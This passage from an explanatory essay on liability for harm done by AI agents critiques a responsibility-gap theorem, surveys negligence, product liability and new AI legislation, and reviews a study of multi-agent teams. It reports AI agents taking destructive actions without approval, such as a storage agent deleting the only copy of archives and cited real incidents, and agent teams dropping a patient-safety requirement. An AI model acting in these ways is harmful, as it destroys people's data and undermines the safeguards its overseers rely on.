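AI agents can also hold shares of the responsibility. In a loop of one person and three agents, the theorem does not rule out assigning all the responsibility, but at least 0.72 of it would belong to software that can't compensate anyone. The result therefore gives little assurance that a person will answer for the loss.

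Tibebu and Shemtaga give the examples of a hospital, a trading firm and a government office. None exceeds its threshold. The trading firm comes closest, with a compound autonomy of 0.621 against a threshold of 0.667. They had to raise its agents' autonomy to produce a case of impossibility.

### Problems in the proof

The argument depends on the claim that no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − *a*. Tibebu and Shemtaga support this claim by arguing that a member's information about the outcome is at most a fraction 1 − *a* of the outcome's entropy. They conclude that the probability has the same limit.

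This doesn't follow, because a common outcome is easy to predict without special knowledge. If a desert is dry on 95% of days, anyone can give a dry day a probability of 0.95 without a forecast. Similarly, suppose the storage engineer knows only that the agent loses the records in 35% of runs. She knows nothing specific to this run, yet she gives a loss a probability of 0.35, which is above the theorem's limit of 0.28 for her.

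The full proof in the appendix doesn't repair this. For two members, it begins with a more sensible limit:

probability ≤ how common the outcome is + √(information / 2)

With no information, this gives the engineer a limit of 0.35, which is correct. But the appendix then gives the final limit as 1 − *a* and doesn't explain why it drops the term for how common the outcome is.

For larger loops, the appendix uses a different argument, in which a member's accuracy in predicting an AI agent's action is at most 1 − *a*. This assumes that she is always wrong about anything she has no information on. But if an agent chooses between two actions at random, a blind guess is right half the time. She also may not need to predict the action. If the agent picks one of four archives at random and deletes it, everyone can predict that the firm will lose an archive, even though the choice of archive is unpredictable.

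Another problem with the two-member loop is that the appendix's argument doesn't limit how well the storage agent can predict the loss. The appendix argues that every member's prediction depends on the behaviour of some autonomous AI agent. That is true of the engineer, but the storage agent has only the engineer to predict, and the theory doesn't give autonomy scores to people. If the agent could foresee the loss with a probability of at least 0.72, it could bear the 0.72 of the responsibility that the engineer can't, and the gap of 0.44 would disappear.

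The proof also doesn't establish that there is always an outcome only the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason, correctly, that outsiders can't change the equations describing how the loop's members behave, but outsiders can change the inputs to those equations. In their hospital example, the loop contains a physician, a diagnostic model and a model that recommends treatments. A resource-allocation model outside the loop sends its output to the treatment model. At the storage firm, a loop of engineer and agent would leave out the user, the developer and whoever was in charge of backups, all of whom could have affected the loss. Once these outsiders can be given shares of the responsibility, the loop's members no longer have to bear all of it.

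Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the threshold. This requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1. They justify that requirement by saying that the causal contributions must be exhaustive, which assumes the conclusion. Suppose the two members of a loop each correctly believe there is a 0.01 chance of losing the records. Together they can bear at most 0.02 of the responsibility, so 0.98 remains unassigned even if the agent has no autonomy.

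### Whether the axioms are reasonable

That example also shows the problem with the foreseeability bound. It is sensible to say that people aren't responsible for what they couldn't foresee, but the bound turns this condition into a limit on how responsible they can be. A surgeon who operates while drunk might expect a 5% chance of killing the patient. If the patient dies, few people would cap the surgeon's responsibility at 5%.

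Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound by citing a legal theory under which liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability concerns who caused a harm that has already happened, while the bound uses the probability beforehand that the harm would happen. The bound also rewards ignorance, because it depends on what a member actually knew. An engineer who never looked at the agent's test results could bear less responsibility than a colleague who did.

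Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who writes that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", and that being fully responsible isn't the same as being solely responsible. If two people fire fatal shots at the same person at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death, and the other's responsibility doesn't reduce his own. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1 either.

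Completeness makes sense for dividing compensation, because the shares have to add up to the total. Even there, the law doesn't always limit each person to a share. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this as support for completeness, but it seems to be better evidence against it.

They consider weaker versions. If only half the responsibility has to be assigned, the threshold for a loop of two rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the storage agent falls below it. They also accept that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group as a whole can be responsible, as some traditions allow.

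The theorem would also be a poor guide to design. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a network without loops governable however autonomous its agents are, and they suggest stopping agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same decision period. But an agent that asks for approval and waits for the answer forms a loop of two with its reviewer, and loops of two have the lowest threshold. For the storage firm, that loop would prevent four fifths of the losses. Yet under the theorem, adding it would be a step towards making accountability impossible, unless it also lowered the agent's autonomy score. Passing each request through two more people would remove the problem under the theorem, even if they understood nothing about the files, because a loop of four has no gap at 0.72.

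### What survives

If each person can bear at most a certain share of the responsibility, and those limits add up to less than 1, then some of it belongs to no one. The organisation then has to relax a limit, leave some responsibility unassigned or change the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a way of relaxing the limits that fits the term "moral crumple zone": the organisation names one human overseer and gives her a share, although she had no effect on the outcome and couldn't foresee it.

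The 3,000 synthetic cases can't support the rest of the argument. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculated the threshold and the unassigned share for each randomly generated network of five people and five AI agents. They found an unassigned share in every case above the threshold and in none below it. But 1 − *n*(1 − *a*) is positive exactly when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so the two calculations had to agree unless the program had a bug. No member had to predict an outcome, so the experiment could not have revealed a member who predicted better than the theorem allows.

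A real test would be fairly easy to run. The engineer and the agent would each write down the probability of losing data before each of several hundred tasks in a sealed copy of the firm's systems. The tester would then check whether well-calibrated predictions ever went above 1 − *a*. They almost certainly would for any kind of loss that happens often enough.

The theorem also leaves more room for transparency to help than it seems to. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that no amount of transparency or auditing can restore accountability "at a fixed autonomy level", but by their own definitions, showing the engineer what the agent believes can lower its autonomy score, so the level wouldn't stay fixed. If the agent had to tell her, before deleting an archive, why it considered the archive unused, she would have the knowledge and control that Matthias requires, provided she also had time to read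 the reason and the power to refuse.

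## Applying liability law and keeping the evidence it needs

Someone has to bear the cost of the lost customer records, whether or not there is a responsibility gap. Courts will mostly decide who pays under rules much older than AI agents. The dispute in the storage case could involve the firm, the customers whose records it lost, the vendor that built the agent into a storage product, and the developer that trained the model.

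### Older rules applied to the storage case

Under the law of negligence, people are liable if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes harm they could have foreseen. In California, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, everyone is responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person was careless too. The storage firm could argue that a careful vendor would have stopped the agent from deleting files that had no copy, since adding one clause to the instruction cut the losses from 35 in 100 runs to 2. The vendor would reply that the firm had switched off approval and kept no backup. It could also rely on any cap on damages in its contract and on many courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses in negligence.

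Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. To prove a defect, a claimant would have to show that the vendor's agent, which destroys a unique archive in about a third of runs, is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, gives the example of an electrician whose faulty wiring starts a fire and whose company has to compensate the homeowners. Software is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong, so courts could extend this rule to AI agents only by analogy. If they did, the storage firm would be liable to its customers for the deletion as if a clerk had done it. Interface adds that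 the principal must have effective control over how the agent works. That condition can't be very strict, though, because employers are also liable for senior staff who decide almost everything for themselves.

Joint and several liability determines who pays when several parties are liable for the same harm. Suppose a court awards the customers $100,000 and finds the firm and the vendor equally responsible. The customers can collect the whole sum from either one, which can then claim $50,000 from the other. If the vendor is bankrupt, the firm pays the full $100,000 and recovers nothing. Percentage shares of responsibility therefore matter mostly to the defendants, when they divide the cost between themselves.

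In all these cases, the claimant has to prove causation, usually with the but-for test and occasionally with the NESS test.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

A Canadian tribunal rejected a defence of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

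The decision is a useful guide to how a court might treat a company that uses an AI system to serve customers, but it came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot in the case only gave wrong information, while an agent can also do damage directly.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defence. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the fault of others.

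Those exceptions allow an argument close to the forbidden one. The storage vendor could not plead that the agent deleted the archive by its own choice, but it could plead that nobody could have foreseen such a choice. The vendor would then need evidence, and the firm could answer it with re-runs, earlier incidents and the vendor's own tests. The statute prevents a defendant from using autonomy as a complete defense, but it doesn't decide who pays.

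The EU AI Act also treats autonomy as a reason to regulate a system rather than as an excuse. It defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". An agent that asks permission before every step and one that never asks can therefore both be AI systems under the Act. The definition sets no scale for measuring autonomy, and the Act contains no general rules on compensation.

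Singapore has gone further in addressing agents specifically. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit an agent's access and the damage it can do, make named people accountable, and require human approval at significant points. The framework is voluntary and creates no new right to sue, but a claimant might cite it as evidence of what a careful organisation does. The storage firm would compare badly because it let the agent delete files permanently without anyone's approval.

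### Europe's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revises EU product liability law to cover software explicitly. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long argued about whether it covers software. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 would start under the old rules, and lawyers could dispute when an updated version counts as a new product.

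The storage firm can't use the new directive to recover its own loss, because only natural persons can claim and the directive doesn't cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes. The firm's customers would probably fail too, because the firm held their records for its business. The customers might still have claims under data protection law, which the directive doesn't affect.

Suppose instead that a woman uses the same agent at home and it deletes the only copy of her family photographs. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

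1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence that it has, such as the trace. The court has to limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes that the product was defective if the vendor fails to disclose that evidence. It does the same if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
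3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show, for instance, that a different program deleted the photographs.

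Re-running the agent could help her establish the defect. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because its product group failed far more often than normal. The patient did not have to prove her own device was faulty. By the same reasoning, a high rate of mistaken deletions in the re-runs might show that the agent was defective, even if no one could explain this particular mistake. It's uncertain how far courts would extend the ruling, because people can expect more safety from a device in their chest than from a program that tidies files.

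The vendor's other defences are limited. It can't exclude its liability by contract, and the court won't reduce the award even if a third party contributed to the damage. The court may reduce it if the woman was at fault, for instance because she ignored a warning about automatic approval. The vendor can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue for destructive deletions after the Replit and PocketOS incidents.

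Europe has no equivalent for claims based on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have given claimants, including companies, similar help with disclosure and causation, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. The storage firm is in one of those gaps and has to rely on its contract and national law.

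### Whether liability should move to developers

Interface argues that liability should shift from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. It counts everyone who builds the model or the software around it as a developer, which would include the storage vendor. Its five levels of autonomy depend on who decides when and how the agent acts, how general its tasks are, and what it can access. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and developers at level 5. One passage assigns level 3 to users, but another describes it as the transition between users and developers.

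The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of the car is not criminally liable for the way it drives itself. Under a 2018 act, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Interface acknowledges there was little evidence of how well this works, because such cars were not yet in use on British roads when it published the brief. British law also requires the authorities to approve a self-driving car before anyone uses it, but nobody approves agents in this way.

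Shifting liability toward developers could give them an incentive to build safeguards that users can't build themselves. If a developer faced more liability for a level 5 agent, it might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before consequential actions. A safeguard built into the product would also protect every customer.

Some American proposals would place liability on developers without using a scale of autonomy:

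- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and exempt deployers and end users. It would also void contracts that force others to cover the developer's losses.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary argues that this would encourage companies to put safety ahead of getting to market quickly.
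- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

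The last of these most closely fits harm by an agent that acted unasked, but it isn't law. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the legislation "forthcoming" and mentions civil penalties, but not this liability. Whether the liability applied would depend largely on who counts as a third party. The storage firm might not qualify because it chose to use the agent, but its customers probably would because they had no say.

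Other proposals would protect developers, which would leave an injured person to sue whoever deployed or used the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from liability if they published information about how they trained their models and what the models were designed to do (VentureBeat, 2025). An Illinois bill filed in February 2026, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect frontier model developers who did not cause harm intentionally or recklessly and who met safety and transparency requirements.

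The incentive argument for keeping liability on the deployer or user is that they decide where the agent works and what it can access. Interface accepts much of this argument and warns that if less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents, expecting someone else to pay. A compromise is to put a duty on both developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would require both to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

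Whether the vendor or its customers can prevent a loss more cheaply depends on the precaution. Suppose 1,000 firms use the storage product. The vendor could add a check for other copies for $200,000, or each firm could write and test its own rule for $500, which comes to $500,000 in total, so it would be better to give the vendor a reason to act. But each firm might be able to back up its most valuable archive for $50, or $50,000 in total. The vendor doesn't know which archive that is, so it would be better to give the firms a reason to make the backups.

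The parties can sometimes correct a poor allocation by contract. If the law made the vendor pay for losses that backups would prevent, the vendor could require its customers to keep backups and charge more to those that refused. The firm's customers have no such contract with the vendor, so the legal rule matters more for them.

A scale of autonomy is also hard to use for assigning liability, because users can change an agent's level. If liability depended only on the level, the storage engineer would have reduced her firm's liability by switching off manual approval. Grading the product by its most permissive setting would not solve this, because the vendor would then be as liable for careful customers as for careless ones.

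Germany's liability rules for cars avoid part of this problem. RAILS's *Liability Perspective for Users of Autonomous Vehicles in the EU* explains that the driver of a level 3 car has to prove that she was not at fault, while for a level 4 car the injured person has to prove that the car's technical supervisor was at fault. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable without fault at both levels, so an injured person can still get compensation as the driver's role shrinks. A similar rule for agents would make the firm liable to its customers, whatever the agent's level of autonomy, and let it recover from the vendor if the product was defective.

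That seems better than a liability rule based mainly on levels. A court can use the level as evidence of how much a user could have done, but it also needs to know who controlled the precaution that would have prevented the loss. In the storage case, the engineer controlled approval, someone else at the firm controlled backups, and the vendor could have built in a check for copies.

### Records a claim needs

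Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had told him because he had kept a screenshot. A claim about an agent usually needs more, and several organisations may hold the evidence:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | What the agent saw and did, and where the run went wrong | Vendor or firm |
| Model version and settings | Whether a re-run tests the same agent | Developer and vendor |
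| Permissions, with the date of each change | What the agent could do without approval, and who allowed it | Firm and its cloud provider |
| Approvals and refusals | Whether a person reviewed the action, and how carefully | Vendor or firm |
| User's request and standing instructions | What people asked for and what they prohibited | User and vendor |
| Identity of the agent and its owner | Who acted, and whom to sue | Whoever issued the agent's account or access token |

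The storage firm would have the user's request and some of the permissions, but it might need the trace from the vendor and access to the old model from the developer. An assessor who wants to re-run the agent also needs the saved state of the run. The record of approvals should cover ordinary days as well as the day of the loss, so that it includes the engineer's past refusals.

It can be hard to tell who acted when an agent uses somebody else's access, as the one at PocketOS did. The cloud provider's log might show only that someone had used a valid token, as it would if an employee had deleted the database. Interface recommends logging what agents do and giving them IDs so that people can tell when an agent has acted. An ID would have to accompany each request and link to a person or company whom a claimant could sue.

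These records also have to last. Under the new EU directive, a claimant has three years to start proceedings from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market. If a vendor deletes traces after 30 days, the evidence will often be gone before she has found a lawyer. Keeping every trace for ten years would be expensive and bad for privacy, since traces can contain customers' personal data. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full traces for a short period, keep records of irreversible actions for much longer, and suspend all deletion once anyone reports a loss.

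The firm should also store these records where the agent can't access them. An agent told to cut the storage bill might well decide that a large folder of old logs is unused and delete it.

Disclosure rules may give companies a reason to keep less evidence. The EU directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that never recorded a trace has none to disclose. A claimant could still argue that the missing trace made her case excessively difficult to prove, but she would have to show by other means that a defect was likely. The AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring. A storage agent would not normally be classified that way. A general duty to log irreversible actions would remove the advantage of having no records, and Interface recommends mandatory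 logging for much the same reason.

### When a team of agents does the work

Identifying the right defendant is harder when one agent delegates work to others. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability frameworks assume a single agent. She notes that many products now divide a request among specialised agents, which different companies may have built. A complete trace would have to combine records from all those companies.

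Teams can also behave differently from a single agent running on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found this across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then investigated the reasons and tested ways to correct it. (The first author here is Siddarth Srinivasan.)

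In their main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of at least $1,445. The researchers could therefore see which goal the agents gave up.

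One study compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

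The researchers then changed how the team worked. In one version, the manager named one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change anyone's files. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Across the five models, the estimated gains over the ordinary team were:

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
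|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 points |

Naming a lead therefore recovered about as much as replacing the team with a single agent, although the results were uneven for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The combination was the most reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

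Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they did find. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between the single agent and the team, and 76% of the gain from naming a lead.

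These percentages are weaker evidence than the gains. The researchers changed the team's structure, but they only observed how often agents tested the program and tried to fix it. A language model classified that behaviour from the traces, and its input included how each run had ended. It had to support each finding with a quotation, which limits the resulting bias but may not remove it.

The safety score also rewards caution even when it is excessive, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case. A higher score therefore means that the agents gave safety more weight, not that they built a better program overall. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller, from about 3 to 17 points. Naming a lead and writing a safety document again worked best, but Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below the single agent. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams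 running on other companies' models may behave differently.

In negligence law, the findings affect what a careful deployer should do. A developer's tests of a single agent don't show how a team of the same agents will behave, so a deployer that relied on them alone might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. Naming a safety lead is an easy precaution, and failing to name one will become harder to excuse if further studies confirm the benefit. But the lead in these experiments was an AI agent, which can't pay damages, so a company that appoints one still needs a person responsible for the team.
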